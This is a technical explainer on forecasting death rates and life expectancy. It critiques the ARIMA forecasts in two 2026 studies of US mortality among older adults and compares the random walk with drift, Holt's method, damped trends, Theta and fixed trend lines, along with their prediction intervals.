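Medical researchers often use ARIMA models to forecast death rates from particular causes. Two studies from 2026 use US death certificates from 1999 to 2020 for people aged 65 and over. They forecast age-adjusted death rates per 100,000 people to 2030 from 22 yearly values.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality trends and disparities in older U.S. adults with atrial fibrillation*, counted deaths where the certificate listed both atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The rate was 65.29 in 2020, and they forecast that it would reach 92.62 in 2030, an increase of 42%. Their text implies that the rate would more than double, because it gives the 2020 rate as 43.63, which is the average for 1999 to 2020.

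All six of Zheng and colleagues' models, for the whole group, each sex and three age groups, have d = 2. The table compares three of the forecasts with a random walk with drift calculated from the paper's 1999 and 2020 rates. The last column shows how many of the six yearly outcomes from 2015 to 2020 fell inside the models' 95% prediction intervals in their test.

| Group | Rate in 2020 | Published forecast for 2030 | Random walk with drift | Random walk with drift on the log rate | Outcomes inside the interval |
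|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.3 | 92.6 | 83.3 | 98.7 | 3 of 6 |
| Women | 52.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 81.6 | 4 of 6 |
| Men | 83.1 | 121.1 | 103.9 | 118.6 | 3 of 6 |

For men, the published forecast rises by 3.8 a year, compared with an average of 2.1 a year since 1999. Part of this gap may arise because the models seem to be fitted to the rates rather than their logarithms. A rate that grows by about 4% a year curves upwards, and differencing the series a second time helps a model follow the curve. On the log scale the same growth is a straight line, and a random walk with drift gives a forecast for the whole group that is even higher than the published one.

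The selection method may also have favoured d = 2. Zheng and colleagues searched over p, d and q together for the lowest Bayesian information criterion, which, like the Akaike criterion, uses the likelihood. Hyndman and Khandakar explain that such scores are not comparable between different values of d. The search used the 16 values from 1999 to 2014, which leaves 15 values after one difference and 14 after two. In the model for the whole group, each value adds nearly three points to the score on average, so a second difference can lower the score just by removing a value. That model also has three coefficients estimated from the remaining 14 values.

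Its point forecasts for 2015 to 2020 were off by 1.5 per 100,000 on average, or 2.7% of the rate. Nearly all were too low, and the average forecast was 1.4 below the actual rate. The 95% intervals did much worse, containing the actual rate in only 50% of years for the whole group and for men, and 67% for women. Coverage across the age groups ranged from 33% to 100%. Zheng and colleagues advise caution because six years is a short test, and 2020 was a pandemic year. Even so, the intervals were probably too narrow, because if they were accurate and the misses independent, three or more misses in six years would happen only about once in 450 tests. The test also does not reach the ten-year horizon of the forecast.

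In *Trends and disparities in depression-related mortality among older adults*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied deaths with depression recorded as the underlying cause. They made their forecasts with Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic procedure, then refitted the models in separate software to examine them. The refit selected ARIMA(0,1,0) with drift, which is the random walk with drift, for the whole group and for women.

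The forecasts for the whole group are therefore easy to check by hand. The rate fell from 2.06 in 1999 to 1.03 in 2020, an average fall of 0.049 a year. Subtracting 0.049 from 1.03 for each year after 2020 gives 0.98 for 2021 and 0.54 for 2030, the same as the published figures.

For men, the refit selected ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift, and the extra moving-average term visibly changes the forecasts. The male rate jumped from 0.71 in 2019 to 0.86 in 2020. A random walk with drift would treat the whole jump as permanent and forecast 0.81 for 2021 and 0.39 for 2030. The published forecasts are 0.71 and 0.26, as one would expect if the moving-average term treats much of the jump as temporary.

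There is more reason to doubt the drift than the choice of p and q. Between 2003 and 2007 the rate for the whole group fell from 2.12 to 1.24, about 85% of the total fall since 1999. In the other 17 years it fell by less than 0.01 a year on average. The drift averages the steep drop over the whole period, and the forecast continues that average decline for another decade. Feng and colleagues note that US states were introducing a new death certificate during the steep drop, so some of it may reflect a change in recording. They also found 20 times as many deaths when they counted every certificate that mentioned depression, and by that measure the rate rose after 2016.

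The models also allow impossible values. Feng and colleagues report some prediction intervals that extend below zero, and the male rate would reach zero around 2035 if the forecast decline continued at the same pace. Modelling log rates would have prevented both.

Feng and colleagues tested the models by forecasting each year from 2015 to 2020 one year ahead. The MAFE was 0.084 for the whole group, 0.077 for women and 0.140 for men. ARIMA did not consistently beat damped-trend exponential smoothing or a random walk without drift. The test has little power to separate the methods, because one year of drift changes the forecast for the whole group by only 0.049, well below the average error. By 2030 the same drift lowers the forecast by 0.49, nearly half the 2020 rate, and six one-year forecasts cannot show whether that decline is realistic.

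## How does exponential smoothing treat the trend?

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods that keep a running estimate of a series' current level and, in most variants, its current trend. Each new observation updates these estimates, and older observations count for less over time. Simple smoothing has no trend, so its forecast is flat. Holt's method continues the latest estimated trend indefinitely, while the damped trend method shrinks it a little every year until the forecast levels off. If life expectancy has been rising, the three forecasts are often nearly the same one year ahead, but over several decades only Holt's method projects a steady rise.

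### The updating equations

Simple smoothing tracks only the level, l(t):

l(t) = αy(t) + (1 − α)l(t−1)

forecast of y(n+h) = l(n)

The smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, the latest observation has a weight of 80%, the one before it 16% and the one before that 3.2%. With α = 1, the level is the last observation, and the method becomes a random walk without drift.

Holt's linear trend method adds a trend, b(t), with its own smoothing parameter β*:

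l(t) = αy(t) + (1 − α)[l(t−1) + b(t−1)]

b(t) = β*[l(t) − l(t−1)] + (1 − β*)b(t−1)

forecast of y(n+h) = l(n) + hb(n)

The new level is a weighted average of the observation and the forecast for that year, and the new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in the level and the old trend.

The damped trend method multiplies the trend by a damping parameter φ, between 0 and 1, every year:

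l(t) = αy(t) + (1 − α)[l(t−1) + φb(t−1)]

b(t) = β*[l(t) − l(t−1)] + (1 − β*)φb(t−1)

forecast of y(n+h) = l(n) + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)b(n)

If b(n) is the current yearly trend, the first forecast year adds φb(n), the second adds φ²b(n), and so on. The total forecast gain in life expectancy approaches a ceiling of φb(n)/(1 − φ), which is nine times the current yearly trend when φ = 0.9.

The invented life expectancy series shows how the updates work. It stood at 78.6 in 2007, after an average gain of 0.30 years per year since 2005. Suppose Holt's method starts from that level and trend, with α = 0.8 and β* = 0.25. The forecast for 2008 is 78.6 + 0.30 = 78.90, and the actual figure is 79.1. The new level is 0.8 × 79.1 + 0.2 × 78.90 = 79.06. The level has risen by 0.46, so the new trend is 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.34. The next two years follow in the same way:

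| Year | Forecast made a year earlier | Actual | New level | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 78.90 | 79.1 | 79.06 | 0.34 |
| 2009 | 79.40 | 79.2 | 79.24 | 0.30 |
| 2010 | 79.54 | 79.0 | 79.11 | 0.19 |

The forecast for 2030 is 79.11 + 20 × 0.19 = 82.9 years. With the same start and smoothing parameters, a damped trend with φ = 0.9 gives 80.2 years for 2030 and never exceeds 80.4. Simple smoothing gives 79.0 for every future year.

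The 2010 figure was 0.54 years below its forecast, which cut Holt's trend by 0.11 years per year. The cut would be the same size however long the series was. In a random walk with drift fitted to 50 yearly changes, a shortfall of 0.54 years in the last year lowers the drift by only 0.01 years per year.

### The statistical form and automatic selection

Updating equations alone give point forecasts but no prediction intervals. Hyndman and Khandakar describe a statistical model that produces the same point forecasts and adds a random error, e(t). For the damped trend it is:

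y(t) = l(t−1) + φb(t−1) + e(t)

l(t) = l(t−1) + φb(t−1) + αe(t)

b(t) = φb(t−1) + βe(t), where β = αβ*

This is a state-space model, in which unobserved quantities, here the level and the trend, generate the observations. The same error appears in all three equations. If life expectancy is one year above its forecast, the level is α higher and the trend β higher than if the forecast had been exact. Setting φ = 1 gives the model for Holt's method, and removing b(t) gives the model for simple exponential smoothing.

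The label ETS stands for error, trend and seasonality, and each component has a code: N for none, A for additive, M for multiplicative or Ad for additive damped. With additive errors, simple smoothing is ETS(A,N,N), Holt's method is ETS(A,A,N) and the damped trend method is ETS(A,Ad,N). Multiplicative errors grow in proportion to the forecast. Using them instead of additive errors, with the same parameters, changes the prediction intervals of these three methods but not their point forecasts.

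The full classification has 30 models, but few suit mortality data. Yearly data have no seasons, and the ets function in R excludes multiplicative trends by default, according to R Documentation's *ets {forecast}*. That leaves three kinds of trend and two kinds of error, or six models. Only three of these work for log death rates, because multiplicative errors require positive data and the logarithm of a rate below 1 is negative.

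Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic procedure chooses among the models as follows:

1. Fit every suitable model, choosing the smoothing parameters and the starting level and trend that make the observed data most probable.
2. Calculate the Akaike information criterion for each model and keep the model with the lowest value. Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, uses the corrected version, AICc.
3. Use that model to forecast as many years ahead as required.
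4. Calculate prediction intervals from a formula or by simulating many possible futures.

For models with additive errors, the criterion is n log(S) + 2q, where n is the number of observations, S is the sum of the squared one-year-ahead errors, and q is the number of smoothing parameters and starting values. Simple smoothing has q = 2, Holt's method has q = 4 and the damped trend has q = 5. The criterion does not include errors 10 or 50 years ahead.

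### How one-year errors decide a 50-year forecast

Holt's method estimates two more quantities than simple smoothing, so it must lower n log(S) by more than 4 points to be chosen. That requires squared errors about 8% smaller with 50 observations and about 15% smaller with 25.

Suppose life expectancy follows a random walk with a drift of 0.10 years per year, and its yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.25 years. A one-year forecast of no change has an average squared error of 0.25² + 0.10² = 0.0725. Including the correct trend reduces this by 14%, to 0.0625. With these average errors, the procedure selects the trend when there are 50 years of data but narrowly selects the flat forecast when there are 25. The corrected criterion makes the flat forecast even more likely in a short series. The choice hardly matters one year ahead, where the typical error is 0.27 years without the trend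 and 0.25 with it, but after 50 years the flat forecast is on average five years too low.

One-year errors on real data can be even closer together. For Spanish men, Shang found an average error across all ages of 0.147 years for the random walk with drift and 0.150 years for the random walk without drift.

Damping is just as hard to detect one year ahead. *Trend methods*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, recommends keeping φ between 0.8 and 0.98. For a current trend of 0.20 years per year, that range implies very different futures:

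| Damping parameter φ | Gain in the first year | Largest possible total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.98 | 0.196 | 9.8 |
| 1 (Holt's method) | 0.20 | No limit |

The first-year gains differ by at most 0.04 years, far less than life expectancy normally fluctuates from year to year. A few unusual years in the fitting period can therefore change the estimate of φ, and with it the ceiling on life expectancy.

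### Is there a case for damping mortality trends?

The case for damping comes mainly from other kinds of data. *Trend methods* reports that forecasts with an undamped linear trend tend to be too high at longer horizons. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, call the damped trend a benchmark that has been difficult to beat, and note that methods for picking a variant for each series had not been more accurate.

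They attribute this success to the method's flexibility. Simple smoothing, Holt's method, a random walk with drift and several other methods are all special cases of the damped trend, so fitting its parameters amounts to choosing among them. Gardner and McKenzie showed this on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. Among the annual series, the fitted parameters implied some form of damping in 71% of cases when the starting trend came from the first five observations, and in 57% when it came from the whole fitting period. Using the whole period also raised the share of series for which the fitted model reduced to a random walk with drift from 8% to 24%.

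The evidence covers short horizons, so it doesn't show that damping works for a forecast of life expectancy in 2070. Gardner and McKenzie tested forecasts on only the last six observations of each annual series. Hyndman and Khandakar report that automatic exponential smoothing did particularly well up to about six periods ahead.

Gardner and McKenzie also interpret φ as the probability that the current trend survives each year. With φ = 0.9, a trend lasts ten years on average. In one version of their model, a new trend then begins whose average value is zero, so a decline is as likely as a rise. This assumption describes national mortality poorly, though it may be reasonable for product sales. Death rates have fallen for generations, and a slowdown has more often led to further gains than to a lasting reversal. Damping is easier to justify when the recent improvement has a single cause that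 will run its course, such as a fall in smoking.

### What the ARIMA equivalents reveal

Each of the three variants with additive errors is also an ARIMA model without a constant. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* gives the exact correspondence:

| Variant | ARIMA equivalent | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | ARIMA(0,1,1) | θ₁ = α − 1 |
| Holt's method | ARIMA(0,2,2) | θ₁ = α + β − 2; θ₂ = 1 − α |
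| Damped trend | ARIMA(1,1,2) | φ₁ = φ; θ₁ = α + φβ − 1 − φ; θ₂ = (1 − α)φ |

The result for simple smoothing takes only two steps. In that model, each observation is the previous level plus an error, y(t) = l(t−1) + e(t), and the level moves by α times each error. Subtracting last year's observation from this year's gives:

y(t) − y(t−1) = αe(t−1) + e(t) − e(t−1) = e(t) + (α − 1)e(t−1)

This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ₁ = α − 1.

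Each variant's long-run forecast depends on its order of differencing, d. Holt's method has d = 2, so using it means assuming that the latest slope will last. Simple smoothing and the damped trend have d = 1 and no constant, so their forecasts must level off. The random walk with drift has d = 1 and a constant, a combination that none of the three variants has except Holt's method in the limiting case where α = 1 and β = 0.

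Automatic ARIMA and automatic ETS can therefore produce quite different long-range forecasts from the same data. Only the additive ETS models are equivalent to ARIMA models, each to one particular kind, although Shang refers to ETS in general as the equivalent of ARIMA. In Shang's test, the two methods differed even one year ahead, with an average error for French men of 0.13 years with ETS and 0.32 with ARIMA.

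Forecasters cannot use the AICc to choose between ETS and ARIMA models, because the two calculate the likelihood in different ways. OTexts compares them by rolling-origin evaluation instead. On Australian air passenger numbers, the average squared error one year ahead was 7.9 for ETS and 9.6 for ARIMA. A mortality forecaster can do the same, but needs to score the longer horizons being forecast as well as the first year.

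### Simple smoothing with drift and the Theta method

Adding a fixed drift to simple smoothing fills the gap between the two families. If b is the drift, the equations are:

y(t) = l(t−1) + b + e(t)

l(t) = l(t−1) + b + αe(t)

forecast of y(n+h) = l(n) + hb

Simple exponential smoothing with drift is equivalent to ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant. With α = 1, it is the random walk with drift. With a smaller α, only part of each shock carries over into the level, which suits a series with occasional bad influenza seasons. For example, with α = 0.6, an unexpected fall of 0.5 years in life expectancy lowers the level by 0.3 years, compared with 0.5 under the random walk, and the slope stays the same.

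A version of this model became well known as the Theta method, which did best in the M3 competition. Its inventors, Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos, presented it in 2000 as a way of splitting a series in two. For yearly data, the standard version has four steps:

1. Fit a regression line to the series.
2. Create a second series by doubling each observation's distance from the line.
3. Extend the regression line, and forecast the second series with simple smoothing.
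4. Average the two forecasts.

In *Unmasking the Theta method*, Hyndman and Billah (2001) replaced several pages of algebra with a much simpler description by showing that the Theta method's forecasts are the same as those from simple exponential smoothing with drift. The drift is half the slope of the regression line, because the method averages a line with the full slope and a flat forecast.

For the invented series, the regression slope is 0.217 years per year, so the Theta drift is half that, 0.109. With α = 0.8, the forecast for 2030 is 81.2 years, compared with 83.0 from the random walk with drift. Halving the slope is a compromise between continued progress and none, and it can work well for a mixed collection of series over a few years. But if life expectancy keeps rising at its past pace, the forecast falls further below the actual value every year.

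Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method*, replaced the fixed drift of half the regression slope with (1 − 1/θ) times the slope, and they estimate θ from the data. A value of 1 gives simple exponential smoothing, 2 gives the standard Theta method, and very large values give nearly the full slope. Estimation still relies on one-year-ahead errors, so a short mortality series may provide little evidence about which value is right for a long forecast.

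### Equal weights or recent years?

The random walk with drift and Holt's method both forecast a straight line but estimate its slope differently. The random walk with drift assumes a constant slope and so gives every past yearly change the same weight. Holt's method assumes that the slope follows a random walk of its own, b(t) = b(t−1) + βe(t), with no long-run average to return to, so recent changes are the best guide to future ones.

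The random walk with drift and Holt's method can weight past changes in life expectancy very differently. Shang fitted each univariate method to a country's entire history, which for Sweden begins in 1751. The random walk with drift gives the change from 1751 to 1752 as much weight as the latest one. Holt's method with α = 1 and β* = 0.2 is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,2,1) model with θ = −0.8. It gives the latest change a weight of 20% and a change 50 years earlier a weight of about three in a million.

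A forecaster who uses the random walk with drift must therefore choose the fitting period carefully, because it determines the slope. In Holt's method, the slope depends mostly on β*. The last ten changes have 89% of the weight when β* is 0.2, but only 18% when it is 0.02. As β* approaches zero, the trend stays close to its starting value, which the software estimates from the whole series, and the forecast approaches that of a random walk with drift.

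Fifty yearly values are often too few to tell a constant slope from a slowly changing one, so estimating β* is difficult for the same reason as choosing d in an ARIMA model.

### What "exponential smoothing" means in published studies

Mortality studies use the name "exponential smoothing" for several methods. Feng and colleagues specified a damped trend in their study of depression deaths, so their forecasts would eventually level off at a constant death rate. Shang reports results under the label ETS, which covers the whole family of exponential smoothing methods. With automatic selection, the variant can change from one age, sex or starting year to the next, so a single average error may combine flat, damped and straight-line forecasts.

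Petnehazi, Gall and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates*, also use the label ETS, but the model they describe has an additive trend and no seasonality, which is Holt's method. They applied it separately to each age in 50 national or regional data sets. They mention logarithms for a neural network and for the Lee–Carter method but not for exponential smoothing, so they probably fitted Holt's method to unlogged rates. On that scale its straight line can fall below zero, and they raised every forecast below one death per million to that minimum. A poor score for "exponential smoothing" in their study is therefore evidence about an undamped trend on that scale, and gives little evidence about how a damped trend or Holt's method on log rates would have performed.

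## How far apart are the three methods after 10, 30 and 50 years?

To compare all the methods, we use one longer invented series in which life expectancy rises from 70.0 to 82.0 over 60 yearly changes, an average gain of 0.20 years per year. The gain averaged 0.25 in the first 40 years and 0.10 in the last 20, and it was also 0.10 in the final year. The yearly errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 years, which is larger than the average gain.

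### The point forecasts

The random walk with drift extends the 60-year average. Suppose Holt's method and the damped trend have both adjusted to the slowdown, so each starts from a level of 82.0 and a trend of 0.10. The damping parameter is 0.95.

| Method | Next year | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift, or ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant | 82.2 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
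| Holt's method, or ARIMA(0,2,1) | 82.1 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| Damped trend | 82.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Simple smoothing, or ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Fixed trend line | 83.5 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 93.8 |

Excluding the fixed trend line, the forecasts for next year differ by at most 0.2 years. After 50 years they differ by 10.0 years, nearly as much as life expectancy rose over the whole series.

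Over the first decade, the choice between the 60-year average and the recent pace matters much more than damping. At a horizon of 10 years, the random walk with drift and Holt's method differ by 1.0 year because of this choice, while damping lowers the forecast by only 0.2 years. By year 50, the difference between the two methods is 5.0 years, and damping lowers the forecast by 3.2 years.

ARIMA appears in three rows because its long-run path depends on d and the constant, and hardly at all on the other terms.

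The fixed trend line is a regression on all 61 values, with gains assumed for simplicity to be steady within each of the two periods. The line rises by 0.21 years per year, but in the last observed year it is at 83.3, while actual life expectancy was 82.0. Its forecast for the next year is therefore 1.5 years above the last observed value.

The fitting period can matter as much as the method. A random walk with drift fitted to only the last 20 changes has a drift of 0.10 and gives the same point forecasts as Holt's method.

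### How fast the uncertainty grows

The width of a prediction interval depends on the standard deviation of the forecast error. If the errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the forecast, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 (*Prediction intervals*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook).

For a random walk whose drift is known exactly, the error h years ahead is the sum of the h yearly errors still to come, e(n+1) + … + e(n+h). These are independent, so their variances add up. If σ is the standard deviation of one yearly error:

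forecast variance = σ²h

With σ = 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.79 years after 10 years, 1.37 after 30 and 1.77 after 50. It grows with the square root of the horizon because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift. The estimate is the average of T yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/T. The forecast multiplies any error in the drift by h, which multiplies the variance by h² and adds σ²h²/T. Past errors are independent of future ones, so the two parts add up:

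forecast variance = σ²h + σ²h²/T = σ²h(1 + h/T)

Clements and Hendry (2000) derive the same formula in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*. With T = 60, the standard deviations rise to 0.85 years at a 10-year horizon, 1.68 at 30 and 2.39 at 50. Drift error accounts for 14%, 33% and 45% of the variance at those horizons, and would reach half at 60 years, when the horizon equals the length of the fitting period. With a shorter fitting period of only 20 yearly changes, the standard deviation at 50 years rises to 3.31 years.

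Software does not always include drift error in its intervals. According to Hyndman's R-bloggers post *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the rwf function in R's forecast package includes it, but the package's Arima function leaves it out when fitting the same model. In the invented example, the rwf interval at 50 years would be 35% wider than the Arima interval. Shang used rwf for the random walk forecasts of life expectancy, so those intervals should include drift error.

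Insurers also have reason to separate the risk of misjudging the trend from year-to-year volatility, and Kleinow and Richards give formulas for this in *Parameter risk in time-series mortality forecasts*. Insurers cannot diversify away the trend risk, because a wrong drift affects all their policyholders together.

### Variances for exponential smoothing

In exponential smoothing, each future error also changes the level and trend that determine later values. Squaring the effect an error still has k years after it occurs, and adding up the squares over k, gives the forecast variance.

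In simple smoothing, the level keeps a share α of each error permanently. The variance h years ahead is therefore:

σ²[1 + α²(h − 1)]

In Holt's method, an error moves the level by α and the trend by β, so its effect after k years is α + βk. Adding up the squares gives the formula in *Forecasting with ETS models*, another section of the textbook:

σ²[1 + (h − 1){α² + αβh + β²h(2h − 1)/6}]

Multiplying out the last term gives β²h³/3 plus terms in lower powers of h, so at long horizons the variance grows with the cube of h. This happens because errors alter the slope, and every change of slope accumulates year after year. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a surprise of 0.25 years in the first forecast year changes life expectancy 49 years later by 1.4 years. In a random walk with known drift, the same surprise changes it by only 0.25 years.

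For the damped trend, the effect after k years is α + β(φ + φ² + … + φᵏ). With φ = 0.95, this rises from 0.8 towards a limit of 2.7, so the variance eventually grows in proportion to h, as it does for a random walk, but about seven times as fast (2.7² ≈ 7.3). The prediction interval therefore keeps widening even though the point forecast levels off.

An ARIMA(0,2,1) model with θ = −0.8 is Holt's method with α = 1 and β = 0.2, so the same formula applies. Without the moving-average term, β would be 1 and the standard deviation after 50 years would be 51.8 years, too large for a useful forecast of life expectancy.

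Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns against following some writers' recommendation to apply σ²h to methods other than the random walk. For Holt's method here, σ²h would give a standard deviation of 1.77 years at a horizon of 50 years, less than a third of the correct figure.

### Why a fixed trend line looks so certain

In a model with a fixed trend line and temporary errors, the errors do not accumulate. If the forecaster knew the line exactly, the variance would be σ² at every horizon. Clements and Hendry give an approximation that includes the error in estimating the line:

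σ²(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

The table compares all the methods with σ = 0.25. Only the second and last rows include estimation error. The other rows treat the drift or the smoothing parameters as known.

| Method | Standard deviation, 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 80% interval after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with known drift | 0.79 | 1.37 | 1.77 | 89.7–94.3 |
| Random walk with estimated drift | 0.85 | 1.68 | 2.39 | 88.9–95.1 |
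| Holt's method | 1.03 | 3.30 | 6.29 | 79.0–95.0 |
| ARIMA(0,2,1), θ = −0.8 | 1.57 | 5.84 | 11.61 | 72.1–101.9 |
| Damped trend | 0.96 | 2.41 | 3.64 | 79.1–88.4 |
| Simple smoothing | 0.65 | 1.11 | 1.42 | 80.2–83.8 |
| Fixed trend line | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 93.5–94.2 |

The trend line's interval is less than a year wide 50 years ahead. It is this narrow entirely because the method assumes that life expectancy always returns to the line, yet in the last observed year life expectancy was 1.3 years below the line, about five times the assumed standard deviation. Simple smoothing also gives a narrow interval, and the outcome would fall outside it if life expectancy kept rising by only 0.10 years per year.

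Extra ARIMA terms can affect the interval more than the forecast. In an ARIMA(1,1,0) model with a constant and φ = −0.4, each surprise partly reverses, so only 1/1.4, or 71%, of it is permanent. With the same σ and an allowance for drift error, the standard deviation after 50 years is about 1.7 years, compared with 2.39 for the random walk. A positive φ would widen the interval. Kleinow and Richards show that ARIMA models can represent mortality series better than simple random walks, so a forecaster should check for dependence between successive changes even though it barely changes the long-run forecast.

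Forecasters who model log death rates calculate the interval on the log scale and then convert its ends back to death rates. Chatfield notes that the converted interval keeps its stated probability but is no longer symmetric. For example, if a death rate starts at 10 per 1,000 and its logarithm falls by an estimated 0.02 a year, based on 60 past changes with a yearly error of 0.03, the forecast after 50 years is 3.7 per 1,000. The 80% interval runs from 2.5 to 5.3, so it extends further above the forecast than below.

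### What the intervals leave out

Hyndman's post lists four sources of uncertainty:

- the random errors still to come
- the estimates of the model's parameters
- the choice of model
- whether the process that produced the past data will continue.

Standard prediction intervals usually account only for random errors. The random walk with drift is one of the few models with a simple interval formula that also accounts for uncertainty in the parameter estimates. For ARIMA models in general, Snyder, Ord and Koehler propose two approximations that allow for estimation error in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, and compare them with the "plug-in" method, which treats the estimates as the true values.

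Chatfield considers parameter error less important than a wrong or changing model, except in series shorter than about 50 observations, where it can matter at long horizons. In an example from Chatfield's review, the statistician David Draper assessed ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total forecast variance to uncertainty within the chosen model, the part that a standard interval measures. Oil prices are much more volatile than life expectancy, so the 20% figure may not apply to mortality.

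The invented series shows how the problem grows with the horizon. Suppose the slowdown is permanent: life expectancy will gain 0.10 years per year on average, with the same random errors as before. A forecaster uses the random walk with drift, estimates a drift of 0.20 and includes drift error in the 80% intervals. The chance that the outcome falls inside the interval is then:

| Horizon | Probability that the 80% interval contains the outcome |
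|---|---|
| 1 year | 77% |
| 10 years | 54% |
| 30 years | 27% |
| 50 years | 14% |

The one-year intervals contain the outcome almost as often as their nominal rate, but the 50-year interval nearly always misses it. The formula allows for sampling error in a constant drift, which here has a standard error of only 0.03 years per year. Because the drift has changed, the estimate is wrong by 0.10, about three standard errors.

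Holt's method allows for future changes of slope, which is why its interval is so wide. But it assumes these changes are small, frequent and similar in size to those in the fitting period. If the estimated β is close to zero because the past trend was steady, the interval will be narrow and will make little allowance for a sudden change.

Choosing the wrong kind of trend also distorts the estimate of uncertainty. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations with growth of 2.5% per period, some following a random walk with drift and others a fixed trend line. When they fitted a trend line to the random walks, the usual formula gave an average standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates varied by 0.51, about 12 times as much. When they fitted a random walk with drift to the trend-line series, the formula overstated the uncertainty about tenfold.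 So a random walk with drift can produce intervals that are much too wide if shocks are temporary, as bad influenza years usually are.

### Allowing for disagreement between models

Combining several methods is one way to include some model uncertainty. Shang and Booth do this for fertility. For each model, they add the forecast variance to the squared distance between the model's forecast and the combined forecast, then take the square root. The combined standard deviation is the weighted average of these square roots.

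Applied with equal weights to the random walk with drift, Holt's method and the damped trend, the formula gives:

| | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 83.3 | 87.6 |
| Average of the three standard deviations | 0.95 | 4.11 |
| Combined standard deviation | 1.09 | 5.54 |

Disagreement between the models adds about 15% to the standard deviation at 10 years and 35% at 50. The combined 80% interval after 50 years runs from 80.5 to 94.7. The only model disagreement it includes is among these three methods, and the equal weights are a judgement. Shang and Booth also tested weights based on past accuracy at each horizon, but setting those weights for a 50-year forecast would require a much longer record than this one.

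Another option is to measure past forecast errors at each horizon and use their spread directly. Chatfield finds that this often works reasonably well but is unreliable when the series is short and the horizon is long.

Prediction intervals that reflect the full uncertainty may be too wide to be of much use. Chatfield reports that the econometrician Clive Granger proposed publishing 50% intervals instead, because they are less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions. Chatfield considers this undesirable because the outcome would fall outside the interval half the time. A 50% interval would also leave out most of the outcomes that matter to a pension scheme, which needs to plan for unusually long lives.

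### What one-year errors reveal about the long run

One-year errors help very little in choosing between the paths. Suppose again that future gains average 0.10 years, so Holt's method has the right slope and the random walk with drift has a slope of 0.20. If both slopes stayed fixed, the MAFE one year ahead would be about 0.20 years for Holt's method and 0.22 for the random walk. The difference in average squared error would reach two standard errors only after about 100 yearly forecasts.

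Testing ten-year forecasts also takes about a century. The two forecasts then differ by 1.0 year instead of 0.10, but ten years of random errors accumulate as well, so the forecaster needs about ten separate decades. Checking for bias is more sensitive. The random walk's one-year forecasts would be too high by 0.10 years on average, a bias that would reach two standard errors after about 25 forecasts. Longer-horizon tests are still necessary because they show how large the errors become and can reveal a change of trend that barely affects one-year errors.

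One-year accuracy can also exaggerate the difference between methods. The next table compares the random walk with drift and the fixed trend line when each is the right model and when it is the wrong one. The errors are calculated from Clements and Hendry's formulas, with 60 years of data and σ = 0.25. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| True behaviour of the series | Forecasting method | Typical error after 1 year | Typical error after 50 years |
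|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Random walk with drift | 0.25 | 2.39 |
| Random walk with drift | Fixed trend line | 0.76 | 2.72 |
| Fixed trend line | Random walk with drift | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Fixed trend line | Fixed trend line | 0.26 | 0.29 |

If the series is a random walk with drift, the trend line's typical error is three times the random walk's one year ahead but only 14% larger after 50 years. Most of the trend line's early error comes from starting at the wrong level, and its slope is almost as accurate as the estimated drift. If the series follows a fixed line, using the random walk adds only about 0.1 years to the typical error at first and 0.3 after 50 years. A random walk with drift is therefore a fairly safe choice for point forecasts even if the series follows a fixed line, though neither model allows for a change in the long-run trend.

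Clements and Hendry also compared four models on UK national income from 1870 to 1993: a random walk with drift, the same model with a moving-average term, a fixed trend line, and a trend line with a lagged value of the series. No model was best at every horizon. The simple trend line was the least accurate up to 50 years ahead, but beyond 50 years the trend-line models were more accurate than the random walks. Choosing a model by its one-year errors would have ruled out the simple trend line. The evidence at the longest horizons is thin because the test included about 70 forecasts for one year ahead but only one for 70 years ahead.

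## Why are simple methods hard to beat in mortality forecasting?

Elaborate mortality models often forecast only slightly better than a random walk with drift, and some do worse. One reason is that life expectancy in rich countries has risen in nearly a straight line, which is the path that a random walk with drift forecasts. Mortality series are also too short to estimate many extra parameters reliably. The best-known elaborate model makes almost the same forecast as the benchmark, and models that start from a fitted value instead of the last observation begin with an avoidable error.

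### A nearly straight line

White (2002), in *Longevity Advances in High‐Income Countries, 1955–96*, studied 21 countries and found that a straight line described the rise in life expectancy well. In 19 of them, a straight line explained more of the variation in life expectancy than in the age-standardized death rate (an overall death rate for a fixed mix of ages) or its logarithm. Life expectancy rose by an average of 0.21 years per year. White also found that countries with unusually high or low life expectancy tended to move towards the group's average, and so did countries with unusually fast or slow gains. The second tendency exposes a weakness of the random walk with drift, which assumes that a country's own past pace will continue.

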